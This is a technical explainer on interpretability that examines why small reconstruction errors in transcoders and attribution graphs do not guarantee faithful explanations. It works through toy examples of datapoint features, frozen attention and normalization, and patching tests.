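A large error can easily stay constant. Suppose the transcoder has no feature for the word "Group" in the acronym prompt, and a researcher suppresses the features for "Digital". If the missing feature doesn't depend on "Digital", its contribution doesn't change. The stored error term still has the right value, and the prediction is as good as if the transcoder had learned the feature.

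For small changes, we can express the mistake through the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that records how fast each output changes with each input:

$$e(x') - e(x) \approx (J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}})(x' - x)$$

The stored error adds nothing to the slope, so the local replacement model responds to small changes at this layer exactly as the transcoder does. The error share depends only on the sizes of the outputs, so it doesn't show whether the two Jacobians agree.

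A Jacobian also has far more entries to match than an output. In Llama 3.2 3B, an MLP output has 3,072 entries and the Jacobian has about 9.4 million. Training constrains the Jacobian indirectly, because a transcoder that is accurate at many neighbouring inputs must have roughly the right slope between them. But training inputs can't densely cover a space with thousands of dimensions.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a related check for transcoders that replace all of a model's MLPs at once. Researchers can give each transcoder the original model's residual stream or one that already contains errors from earlier layers. They can also replace one MLP at a time. A reconstruction that copied each MLP exactly would do about equally well in all three settings. The error share is measured only in the first.

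### A feature with no error and the wrong inputs

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The layer computes the absolute value of each entry of its input, which takes two neurons per entry:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Most of the inputs are random vectors with entries between −1 and 1, many of them zero. The exception is a vector $p$ that recurs in the training data. Its first three entries are 1 and the rest are 0, so we write only the first three, $p = (1, 1, 1)$.

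A transcoder that copied the neurons would have three active features on $p$. Feature F1 would compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and write to the first output, and F2 and F3 would do the same for the second and third. Olah found that a transcoder can instead learn a single feature that recognizes $p$ and writes $p$, which he calls a datapoint feature. A simple version, D, computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes that value times $(1, 1, 1)$. On $p$ its activation is 3 − 2 = 1, so it writes $(1, 1, 1)$, which is exactly the layer's output. These are the two graphs for $p$:

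```
Features that copy the neurons        Datapoint feature

x1 ──> F1 ──> y1                      x1 ──┐       ┌──> y1
x2 ──> F2 ──> y2                      x2 ──┼─> D ──┼──> y2
x3 ──> F3 ──> y3                      x3 ──┘       └──> y3
```

Both graphs have replacement and completeness scores of 1 because neither has any influence from error nodes. The graph with D looks better because it has one feature to interpret instead of three. But D takes a third of its input from each entry of $x$ (its bias of −2 gets no share), so each output gets a third of its influence from each input. Someone reading this graph would conclude that the second output is 1 partly because $x_1$ is 1, but in the layer itself $x_1$ has no effect on the second output.

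The Jacobians at $p$ show the difference that the scores miss:

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{D} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we set $x_1$ to zero, the input becomes $(0, 1, 1)$ and the layer outputs $(0, 1, 1)$. D's activation is 2 − 2 = 0, so it outputs $(0, 0, 0)$. The error on $p$ was zero, so the stored error term adds nothing, and the local replacement model wrongly predicts that all three outputs become zero.

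The table compares D with two other transcoders, one with all three correct features and one that learned only F1.

| Active features on $p$ | Error on $p$ | Error share | Prediction for (0, 1, 1) | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, F2, F3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| D | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| F1 only | (0, 1, 1) | 2/3 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

The transcoder with only F1 has the largest error, but it correctly predicts the effect of removing $x_1$. The features it lacks don't depend on $x_1$, so the stored error still gives their correct contribution. It would fail if we removed $x_2$, because the stored error would keep the second output at 1. However, its graph shows the second and third outputs coming entirely from error nodes, so it doesn't misrepresent which inputs they depend on.

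Besides D, the transcoder that Olah trained had features for the three individual entries, but training had rotated their input directions so that they stayed inactive on $p$. Removing $x_1$ could activate some of them. Suppose that the feature for the second entry computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3)$ and the other two follow the same pattern (weights invented for illustration). All three are 0 on $p$, so the graph for $p$ would still contain only D. On $(0, 1, 1)$ the second and third each have an activation of 0.5, so the transcoder outputs $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$, half the correct answer.

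### When datapoint features form

Olah names two necessary conditions for a transcoder to memorize an input that the layer treats like any other. The input has to recur in the transcoder's training data, and training has to penalize active features. The penalty matters because D reproduces $p$ with one active feature while the correct solution needs three, so the transcoder avoids the penalty on two features every time $p$ appears. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the product of the two determined whether datapoint features formed. They appeared even when $p$ made up 5% of the inputs.

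D's mistakes on other inputs are too rare to noticeably raise the average error. D can be active only if the three entries add up to more than 2, which requires all three to be nonzero because no entry exceeds 1. When all three are nonzero and random between −1 and 1, their sum exceeds 2 one time in 48. If each entry is nonzero a tenth of the time, D is active on about one random input in 48,000.

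To detect datapoint features, Olah took what each feature writes on $p$, a vector $c$, and compared its match with $p$ as a whole to its match with the best single entry:

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(c \cdot \hat{p} - \max_{j}\, c_j\big)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is $p$ scaled to length one, and $j$ runs over the first three entries. D writes $(1, 1, 1)$, so its score is 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. F1 writes $(1, 0, 0)$, so its score is ReLU(0.58 − 1) = 0. The sum over all features is what Olah calls a crude measure of how much the transcoder has memorized. He also compared each feature's output on a large sample of inputs with a list of ideal features, which included the correct ones and the memorized one. Without repetition, the transcoder learned almost exactly the correct features.

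Both measurements require knowing the correct mechanism in advance, and nobody knows it for a language model. Suppose a transcoder has a feature that responds to one frequently repeated passage, such as a software licence. Language models probably do memorize some passages, and if the model memorized this one, the datapoint feature describes the mechanism correctly. If the model instead writes the passage using its general knowledge of grammar and vocabulary, the same feature is an artifact of the transcoder. The reconstruction error could be zero in both cases.

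### Do broad data and layer-by-layer matching prevent this?

Ameisen and colleagues train the transcoder on a broad range of text and require it to reproduce every MLP's output, not just the model's final answer. They hope this keeps it close to the original mechanism. On broad data, a transcoder that produces the right output for the wrong reason should eventually produce a wrong one.

The toy model shows the limits of broad data. In the run with 5% repetition, the other 95% of the inputs were random, and a datapoint feature does nothing on most of them. Broad data penalizes a wrong feature only when the feature is both active and wrong on some of the inputs. For D, those would be inputs that resemble $p$ but aren't quite $p$.

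Layer-by-layer matching is the stronger argument, and Olah makes it too. Many sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list, so you can't tell from the result which one ran. But if two algorithms had the same memory contents after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. A transcoder is similarly constrained because it has to reproduce the model's state after each MLP with only one nonlinear step.

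A small error contribution limits how far a transcoder can diverge from the model's mechanism, but the two can still differ inside each layer. The absolute-value model has only one layer, and D matches its output on $p$ exactly. The features inside a layer also determine which of its inputs lead to which of its outputs, and the edges of an attribution graph describe these connections.

The argument is even weaker for cross-layer transcoders, which can match every layer's output without computing later outputs from earlier ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model, these transcoders can rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of single-step circuits.

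There is some evidence that having to reproduce a layer's computation helps recover the true features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders on a test model whose true features were known. The transcoder had a lower normalized error (0.01 against 0.038), and its decoder vectors matched the true ones better, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 against 0.465 for the autoencoder. The paper attributes this to the transcoder having to reproduce what the MLP does, whereas an autoencoder only has to reproduce its own input. But a cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the transcoder's features still pointed well away from the true ones even though its error was only 1%.

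Ameisen and colleagues don't regard their two measures as a guarantee. They write that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function from the original model's and might fail on unfamiliar inputs.

Addition in real models may be a case where the error is small but the features are not the mechanism. In graphs for sums such as 36+59, transcoder features act like entries in a lookup table. One, for example, responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues conclude that transcoders may match a model's behaviour prompt by prompt without capturing the geometry of its representations. A lookup table with enough entries could give the right sum for every pair of two-digit numbers, so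 testing it on more of these sums would not raise its error.

### Larger dictionaries

A smaller error does not necessarily mean a more faithful transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed their original 18-layer model and its local replacement model in the same way and compared their responses. Larger dictionaries have smaller errors, but the largest ones matched the original slightly less well than smaller ones.

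This result shows that faithfulness can stay flat or fall while the error shrinks. It doesn't show that more features generally make a transcoder worse, because the difference in direction was mild and Ameisen and colleagues report only signs of a decline. Faithfulness may stay flat or fall because features become narrower as dictionaries grow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features appeared to become less general as the transcoder grew. A datapoint feature is the extreme case of a narrow feature.

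In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues report a similar trend for the Jacobian of the same 18-layer model. The cosine similarity between the MLP's Jacobian and the transcoder's, with each matrix treated as one long vector, appeared to decline as transcoders grew. They point out that each active feature responds to a single input direction, so a transcoder with 100 active features responds to at most 100 independent directions. A small input change orthogonal to all of them leaves the transcoder's output the same, unless it activates another feature. One hundred features may be enough to reproduce one output vector closely, but the MLP can respond to thousands of directions.

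Part of this mismatch may not matter. Olah argues that superposition blurs an MLP's Jacobian. If ten neurons represent one active feature, they also respond weakly to the other features they help to represent, and a good explanation should leave those responses out. A perfectly faithful set of features could therefore have a Jacobian somewhat different from the MLP's. For this reason, Olah suggests adding the Jacobian to the training objective but doesn't recommend forcing an exact match.

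### Similar errors, different features

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders for open models with a much simpler replacement, the MLP's own neurons with all but the most active set to zero. Without further training, the pruned neurons reconstruct the MLP outputs of Gemma 3 4B with a larger squared error than predicting the average output every time would give. But in the later layers, the pruned neurons' Jacobian matches the MLP's at least as well as the transcoder's does.

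The transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. Features that closely copy individual neurons, which Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, reached about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. So the other features can reduce the error by helping the transcoder reconstruct the output, but add almost nothing to how well it matches the MLP's response to small changes.

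They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Most features in one transcoder had no close counterpart in the other. For transcoders with about a million features, only 22,000 recurred, and these accounted for 13.7% of feature activations. For most of the sizes tested, more than half of the recurring features were neuron features.

In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski started each feature's input direction at that of a neuron instead of a random one. Training reached the same loss in less time, and 92% of the features ended up with an input direction similar to some neuron's, compared with 11% when the starting weights were random. Because two such different dictionaries reached the same loss, researchers can't use the loss to determine which of them, if either, consists of the steps that the model takes.

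Shabalin and Piotrowski mostly studied per-layer transcoders, and they compared Jacobians rather than responses to larger interventions, which limits their results. They also found cases where transcoder features are clearly involved in the computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of features that match a known group of addition neurons cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The evidence for those features was their resemblance to neurons and the effect of the intervention, not a small error.

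### What the size of the error can and can't support

A large error share limits what a researcher can claim from a graph, but a small one doesn't show that the features are the mechanism.

Unlike the exact match, a small error rules out transcoders that learned nothing useful, since a random transcoder would have a large error. But training minimizes the error, so we should expect a small one whether the features are right or wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trained transcoder has a small error share 95% of the time when its features are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1.19, which raises a researcher's confidence that the features are right from 30% to 34%.

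The error share is also a poor basis for choosing between two sets of features. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, graphs built from pruned neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from one widely used set of Gemma transcoders, at the numbers of active features that researchers normally use. A researcher who chose by replacement score alone would pick the transcoders, even though the neurons match the MLP's Jacobian at least as well in later layers.

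*Cross-Layer TopK* proposes a new way to distribute active features across the layers of a CLT and reports higher replacement and completeness scores than existing methods. It describes the resulting circuits as more complete and takes the scores to indicate "better circuit-level interpretability". The scores support the claim about completeness, but they don't show that the features in those circuits depend on the same inputs as the computation they replace.

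## What do frozen attention patterns and normalization hide that error nodes do not record?

Freezing attention patterns and normalization denominators hides every effect that a word or feature has by changing them. Error nodes record only what the transcoders miss, and as Barez and colleagues point out, the replacement model keeps the original model's attention computation. When researchers freeze an attention pattern, the graph leaves out whatever caused that pattern, and no node records the omission. A graph could therefore have an error share of zero and still omit the step that decided the answer.

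### What freezing an attention pattern drops

If the residual stream changes by a small amount $\delta h$, a head's update to position $t$, the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{t,j} W_O W_V h_j$, changes by

$$\sum_{j} A_{t,j}\, W_O W_V\, \delta h_j \;+\; \sum_{j} \delta A_{t,j}\, W_O W_V\, h_j$$

The first sum is the change in the information at each position, moved with the old weights. The second comes from the change in the weights. Freezing keeps only the first sum. On the unperturbed prompt, $\delta h$ is zero, so dropping the second sum does not change the output.

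The weights come from attention scores, which compare the stream at the receiving position with the stream at each sending position. Leaving out a constant scale,

$$S_{t,j} = h_t^\top W_{QK}\, h_j, \qquad A_{t,j} = \frac{e^{S_{t,j}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{t,k}}}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A feature can raise a score through $W_{QK}$ and write nothing that $W_O W_V$ passes on. Its edge through the frozen head is then zero, however much it affects where the head attends.

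A hypothetical model answers a two-option question with one attention head. An earlier MLP feature marks the correct option, and this mark adds 3 to the head's attention score for that option's position. The head copies only the options' letters to the final position, not the mark. The logit for each letter is 10 times the attention on its option. On the recorded prompt, B is correct.

| | Attention on A, B | Logits for "A", "B" |
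|---|---|---|
| Recorded prompt, both models | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.5, 9.5 |
| Mark moved to A, original model | 0.95, 0.05 | 9.5, 0.5 |
| Mark moved to A, frozen pattern | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.5, 9.5 |

If the transcoder reproduces every MLP output exactly, the graph has no error influence and a replacement score of 1. Nearly all of the "B" logit still comes from the token "B", and the feature that marks the correct option has an edge of zero to both logits. Pruning would remove that feature, although it decides the answer.

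Letting gradients flow through the attention pattern would only partly fix this. Without the mark, the head would attend equally to both options and the "B" logit would fall from 9.5 to 5, so the mark adds 4.5. The gradient at the recorded scores is about 0.45 per unit of score, which gives an estimate of only 1.4 for the mark's effect. Softmax barely responds to small changes once one score is far ahead, so a local gradient understates the effect of the feature that put it ahead.

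Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing as a standard way to divide the work. Researchers first explain what the model does given its attention patterns, then why it attends where it does. The first part is linear and easy to trace. An attribution graph covers only that part, and its scores don't show that the second part is missing.

### What freezing normalization drops

The stream $x = (3, 4)$ has length 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8). The table compares true normalization with a version that always divides by 5.

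| Change to the stream | New stream | True result | Frozen result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Double it | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Add 1 to the first entry | (4, 4) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| Add (−0.4, 0.3) | (2.6, 4.3) | (0.52, 0.86) | (0.52, 0.86) |

The frozen version does well in the last row because (−0.4, 0.3) is at right angles to the stream and hardly changes its length. For small changes in general, with $\hat{x}$ for the stream scaled to length one, the true result changes by

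$$\frac{1}{\lVert x \rVert}\Big(\delta x - \hat{x}\,(\hat{x} \cdot \delta x)\Big)$$

and the frozen result by $\delta x / \lVert x \rVert$ alone. The dropped term is the part of the change that points along the existing stream.

In the third row, adding 1 to the first entry lowers the second from 0.8 to 0.71, because it makes the stream longer, which increases the normalization denominator. A feature that writes only to the first entry therefore weakens every later feature that reads the second, but the graph has no edge between these features.

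Normalization also limits how far a perturbation can grow. If a researcher doubles the residual stream, the next MLP in the original model receives the same normalized input and writes the same update. With normalization frozen, the MLP's features receive twice the input and write a larger update, which enlarges the next layer's input. This would explain why perturbations in the local replacement model have effects of the wrong size, as Ameisen and colleagues suspect.

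The suspicion is plausible, but they report no test that isolates it. The mismatch in magnitude was worse for larger dictionaries. The frozen denominators don't depend on dictionary size, so normalization can't be the whole explanation unless larger dictionaries also amplify perturbations more. Running the local replacement model with recomputed denominators and everything else unchanged would help settle the question.

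### Two graphs that miss the deciding step

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention wasn't central to the computation. They also found many prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless", and describe two such prompts.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. It shows that the model repeated a name from earlier in the text, but not why it attended to that name.

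Earlier research on small models had found a likely reason. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Here they would attend to "Sally" because it came after "Aunt". But the graph would look much the same if the model repeated the most recent name, or any name in the text. These mechanisms would give different answers on a prompt that mentioned both an Aunt Sally and an Uncle Bob. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backward on this example, since older methods could explain it.

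The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", to the token "B" itself, and to features that promote saying "B". It does not show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year.

The researchers investigated by hand and found three features that seem to be active on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features are crucial. They form part of the missing step, much like the mark in the two-option example. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that attention is the key part of the computation on many kinds of prompts, so the published case studies probably make frozen attention look less harmful than it is.

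### Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover attention. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, so the stream at any position is a sum of feature vectors $v_f$ times their activations $a_f$, plus a bias and an error. Substituting this sum for both $h_t$ and $h_j$ in the attention score and multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features,

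$$a_f\, a_g\; v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g$$

with $f$ at the receiving position and $g$ at the sending position, plus terms that involve the biases and errors. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution, after the query and key matrices. The largest terms show which pairs of features led the head to attend there.

The terms add up exactly to the attention score, but this agreement is also forced. The sum includes the autoencoder's error, so even an untrained autoencoder's terms would add up to the same score. The evidence has to come from whether the large terms make sense and from what happens when researchers change the features in those terms.

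If 100 features are active at each of two positions, one head has 10,000 feature-pair terms to consider for those two positions alone. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead proposes training the model further so that its attention becomes sparse. But the explanation then applies to the retrained model, which may not compute its answers in the same way as the original.

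Researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge. An edge can connect transcoder features many layers apart, and it may pass through any head, or none, at each layer in between. With 10 layers of 12 heads, there are $13^{10}$ possible routes, about 138 billion, before counting positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer of heads and they can compute each head's share of it.

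They considered replacing attention layers with transcoder-like features or training autoencoders on attention outputs, but both designs accumulated error in the residual stream, and error nodes dominated the resulting graphs. But in the design they chose, the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear. They warn that those edges may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt in question, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve.

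#### The two failed cases again

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries information from "Sally" to the final token. The QK attributions suggest that these heads attend to names of any kind and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. Before that, other heads move information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" by matching features for first names with features for titles that precede a name.

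To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose roughly 3–10% of the model's heads and suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the input that determines those heads' attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the original attribution graph, these features could affect the answer only through the information the heads moved.

Freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads more than halved the number of heads needed for the same effect. The suspected reason is that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers begin to attend there and compensate. Frozen patterns prevent this compensation, so a test that holds attention fixed can overstate how much a few heads matter.

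On the multiple-choice prompt, the heads that carry the answer tend to attend to positions with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers suppressed these features on option B and injected them on option A or C, and they regard the results as validating the mechanism. Features for 1945 as the end of the war and for "end of World War 2" in the question appear to activate the "correct answer" features. The researchers couldn't trace the connection further because error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions, but those nodes at least mark the gap in the graph.

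#### When the heads make the difference

In another of their examples, two answers differ mainly in which heads carry the information. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of that.

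Features on "banana" feed a "plausible properties" feature when the colour fits and a "discordant statements" feature when it doesn't. The input features differ somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the different results. The attention heads that attend to "banana" also differ, with one group attending when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Both groups respond to whether the colour features match the banana features.

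The researchers injected a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads (the input from the receiving position). This changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". With frozen attention patterns, a graph for either prompt would show banana features leading to the answer and leave out the comparison of colours.

#### What the repair still holds fixed

QK attribution explains attention scores, but the attention pattern depends on how each score compares with those at other positions. If a head's score is 5 for "Sally" and 4 for the only other position, "Sally" gets 73% of the attention. If the other score were 2, "Sally" would get 95%, though the explanation of its score would be the same. The method gives the terms for every position, including negative ones, but researchers have to find the important inhibitory terms by hand.

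The graph's edges still use the attention weights recorded on the original prompt. Each head's contribution to an edge is the product of the two features' activations, the head's attention weight, and the match between what the head moves and the target feature. Kamath and colleagues therefore add an explanation of the attention weights alongside the frozen graph, whose edges stay as local as before. They linearize any normalization step that precedes the query and key matrices. Many models also encode position by rotating the queries and keys, which affects the attention scores through information that isn't in the residual stream.

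The graph describes the original model's forward pass and includes the autoencoders' errors, so it must match the model's output for the same reason as before.

### Replacing the attention layers as well

The other repair gives attention its own sparse features. Individual heads may be the wrong units, as neurons are, because one head can take part in several behaviours and one behaviour can be spread over several heads. Researchers call this attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described preliminary experiments on the problem at Anthropic and asked readers to treat them like results shared at a lab meeting.

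The research group OpenMOSS developed low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa feature works like a very small attention head. It has its own query and key matrices, but it reads a single number from each position:

$$z_t = \sum_j A_{t,j}\,(w_V \cdot x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the input at position $j$, $w_V$ is the direction the feature reads, and $z_t$ is the feature's activation at position $t$. The feature writes $z_t$ times a fixed vector, as a transcoder feature does. Only a few Lorsa features are active at each position, and each term of the sum is the contribution of one earlier position.

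OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders into what it calls complete replacement models in February 2026, according to *Llamascopium*, its software library for training sparse dictionaries. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, added them that April. According to Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, users can generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which attention features are a separate type of node. Selecting an attention feature shows which features, and which pairs of query and key features, contributed most to where it attends. The announcement gives no figures for how often the model matches Qwen's answers without corrections or for how much influence error nodes have.

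These graphs can show more than frozen ones, but linear edges still require fixed attention patterns, because a Lorsa feature's activation depends linearly on the residual stream only if its own $A_{t,j}$ stays constant. The separate list of query and key contributors fits a design in which the edges are computed with the pattern fixed and the list is used to explain the pattern. Replacing attention leaves normalization nonlinear, so linear edges also require constant denominators.

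The output match is guaranteed only when the model includes error terms. A Lorsa layer's output differs from that of the attention layer it replaces, and researchers can add the difference back as a constant error term, as they do for MLPs. The earlier proof then applies to attention in the same way as to MLPs, so the logits match whatever the Lorsa features are. Without error terms, the model can disagree with the original, so its rate of agreement is a real test.

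The new error terms are useful because gaps in the explanation of attention now show up in the error share. But they can also make the better graph look worse. With frozen attention, the original heads move information perfectly and add nothing to the error share. When Lorsa features replace those heads, every mistake in reconstructing attention lowers the replacement score. Comparing the scores of the two kinds of graph would therefore favour the one that leaves attention unexplained. As with transcoders, a small error also wouldn't show that a Lorsa feature attends to a position for the same reason as the original heads.

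### Tracing without freezing

Researchers can also drop the linear edges and measure effects by rerunning the model. Lin, Jin and colleagues did this in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) for Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained transcoders and Lorsa features on chess positions, with one token for each of the 64 squares. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently features and neurons responded to a recognizable pattern. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the model's own neurons 2.05.

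For each feature, they subtract its contribution from the residual stream and let the rest of the model run normally. The change in a move's probability gives the feature's effect on that move, and the relative change in a later feature's activation gives the edge between the two features. Attention patterns and normalization denominators respond to the subtraction, so these measurements include effects that act through them.

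In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the model gave that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced how attention features carry information about White's bishop to the square where the queen would give mate. They attribute the lower percentage for checkmate to features that put too much weight on defending against threats linked to a pawn.

These claims don't depend on an exact match, because the researchers measured the effects in the chess model itself. But unlike linear edges, their edges may combine a direct effect with indirect ones that run through features in between, and a feature's incoming edges don't add up to its activation. If several features can do the same job, removing them one at a time may show little effect. The pathways also contain only features, with no error nodes to record what the dictionaries missed.

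## Which tests of the replacement model could it fail?

The replacement model could fail three kinds of published test. Without error terms, it could predict a different next token from the original model. Suppressing one of its features could have the wrong effect on features several steps later. Its internal state could also respond to a disturbance differently from the original's. The construction guarantees that the local replacement model's logits match and that each feature's incoming edges add up, so checking these can only expose bugs. Testing the direct effect of one feature on another falls between these checks and the three tests, because the same weights determine both the prediction and the result.

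Ameisen and colleagues describe all six checks, which the table sorts by whether the construction fixes the answer in advance.

| Check | Could it fail? | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The local replacement model's logits match the original's | No | Error terms restore every MLP output | Exact match |
| A feature's pre-activation equals the sum of its incoming edges | No | With attention and normalization frozen, only linear operations lie between features | Exact match |
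| Changing one feature changes another directly, with attention frozen | Hardly | The edge and the experiment use the same weights | Confirmed "for free" |
| The replacement model without error terms picks the same next token | Yes | Errors compound and attention patterns drift | 50% of filtered prompts |
| Suppressing a feature affects later ones through features in between | Yes | The original MLPs have to carry out the steps in between | Correlation of 0.72, which includes direct effects |
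| The two models' internal states respond alike to a disturbance | Yes | Transcoder features may respond differently from the MLPs | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, then worse |

### Effects that come "for free"

Ameisen and colleagues test a graph by changing features in the original model and measuring what happens. If the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, they remove A's decoder vectors from the MLP outputs and check how far B's activation falls. With attention frozen, A's direct effect on B is the same linear calculation that gives the edge weight, so the experiment mostly repeats the arithmetic behind the prediction. MLPs between A and B can still respond and alter the result, so the researchers call such effects "nearly forced to be confirmed". If they also hold those MLPs fixed, the prediction can't fail.

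Even meaningless features can pass this test. In the earlier two-layer toy model, the arbitrary transcoder's layer 1 feature writes (3, 0) and its layer 2 feature reads the first entry of the stream. Neither feature corresponds to anything in the model. Subtracting (3, 0) from the original first MLP's output changes the stream after layer 1 from (2, 3) to (−1, 3). The layer 2 feature's input falls from 2 to −1 and the feature switches off, as its incoming edge of 3 implies.

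The next step is informative because the original second MLP has to respond. In the local replacement model, switching off the layer 2 feature leaves only the stored error term, so the layer's output changes from (1, 1) to (1, 5). The neuron in the original model computes ReLU(3 + 1) = 4 and writes (4, 4). The local replacement model predicts a change of (0, 4), but the true change is (3, 3). Comparing both entries shows the mistake, but a researcher who checked only whether the second layer now favours "yes" more strongly would count this as a success.

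### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so changing it at one layer would test only part of an edge. But adding the change to the residual stream at every layer while the model runs can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model MLP 3 computes the layer 3 contribution from MLP 2's output. If a researcher subtracts the feature's contribution at layer 2, MLP 3's output drops in response, so subtracting the contribution at layer 3 as well removes it twice.

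Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activations.
2. Choose a feature $s$ with activation $a_s$, a factor $M$ and a range of layers.
3. For every layer $\ell$ in the range, calculate what the MLP output would be if the feature's activation were $M$ times as large:

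$$y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a_s\, W_{dec,s}^{\ell}$$

4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values, so that none of them responds to changes in earlier layers.
5. Let the model compute the layers after the range itself, with the recorded attention patterns, and measure the later features and the logits.

Here $W_{dec,s}^{\ell}$ is the vector that the feature writes to layer $\ell$. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and a factor of −1 reverses its contribution.

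The researcher sets every MLP output inside the range, so results there don't show how the original model responds. Suppose feature A in layer 1 excites B in layer 5, which excites C in layer 9, and the researcher suppresses A. If the range covers layers 1 to 4, B's fall follows directly from the intervention, but C falls by the predicted amount only if the original MLPs from layer 5 onwards respond as the graph implies. If the range covers layers 1 to 8, the MLPs in layers 5 to 8 can't respond, and C changes only by A's direct effect on it. If the range covers all layers, the experiment doesn't test the model's response at all.

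The choice of range affects the result in the acronym graph. The "Analytics" features act on the "DAG" logit mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which are in layer 13 and later. As the last layer of the range moves later, the effect of suppressing "Analytics" should therefore level off before layer 13 and then shrink. The shrinking is an artifact of the method, because a longer range stops more of the "say" features from passing the change on.

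The researchers also describe iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the patched range so that they respond to the change. It captures effects that constrained patching blocks, but it relies on the transcoder to compute those effects and repeatedly converts between the residual stream and the features, so errors can cascade. It is also a less precise test of particular edges, because more than the chosen feature changes.

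### The next token without corrections

The next-token test removes the error terms and lets the attention patterns change. Ameisen and colleagues report 50% agreement for their largest 18-layer CLT, but agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text because they filter out prompts that the original model completes with high confidence.

A single mistake anywhere in the model can ruin a completion, so the researchers call this a "hard" evaluation. A failure doesn't show where the features went wrong. If one poor feature in layer 3 changes the answer by changing an attention pattern, the rest of the explanation might still be sound.

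Agreement with the original model is also weaker evidence of shared mechanism than it appears, because the filter keeps only prompts where the original predicts the true next token. On those prompts, agreeing with the original is the same as being right, so any competent language model would often agree, even if it worked differently. Running an unrelated model of similar ability on the same prompts would show how much of the 50% agreement reflects general competence.

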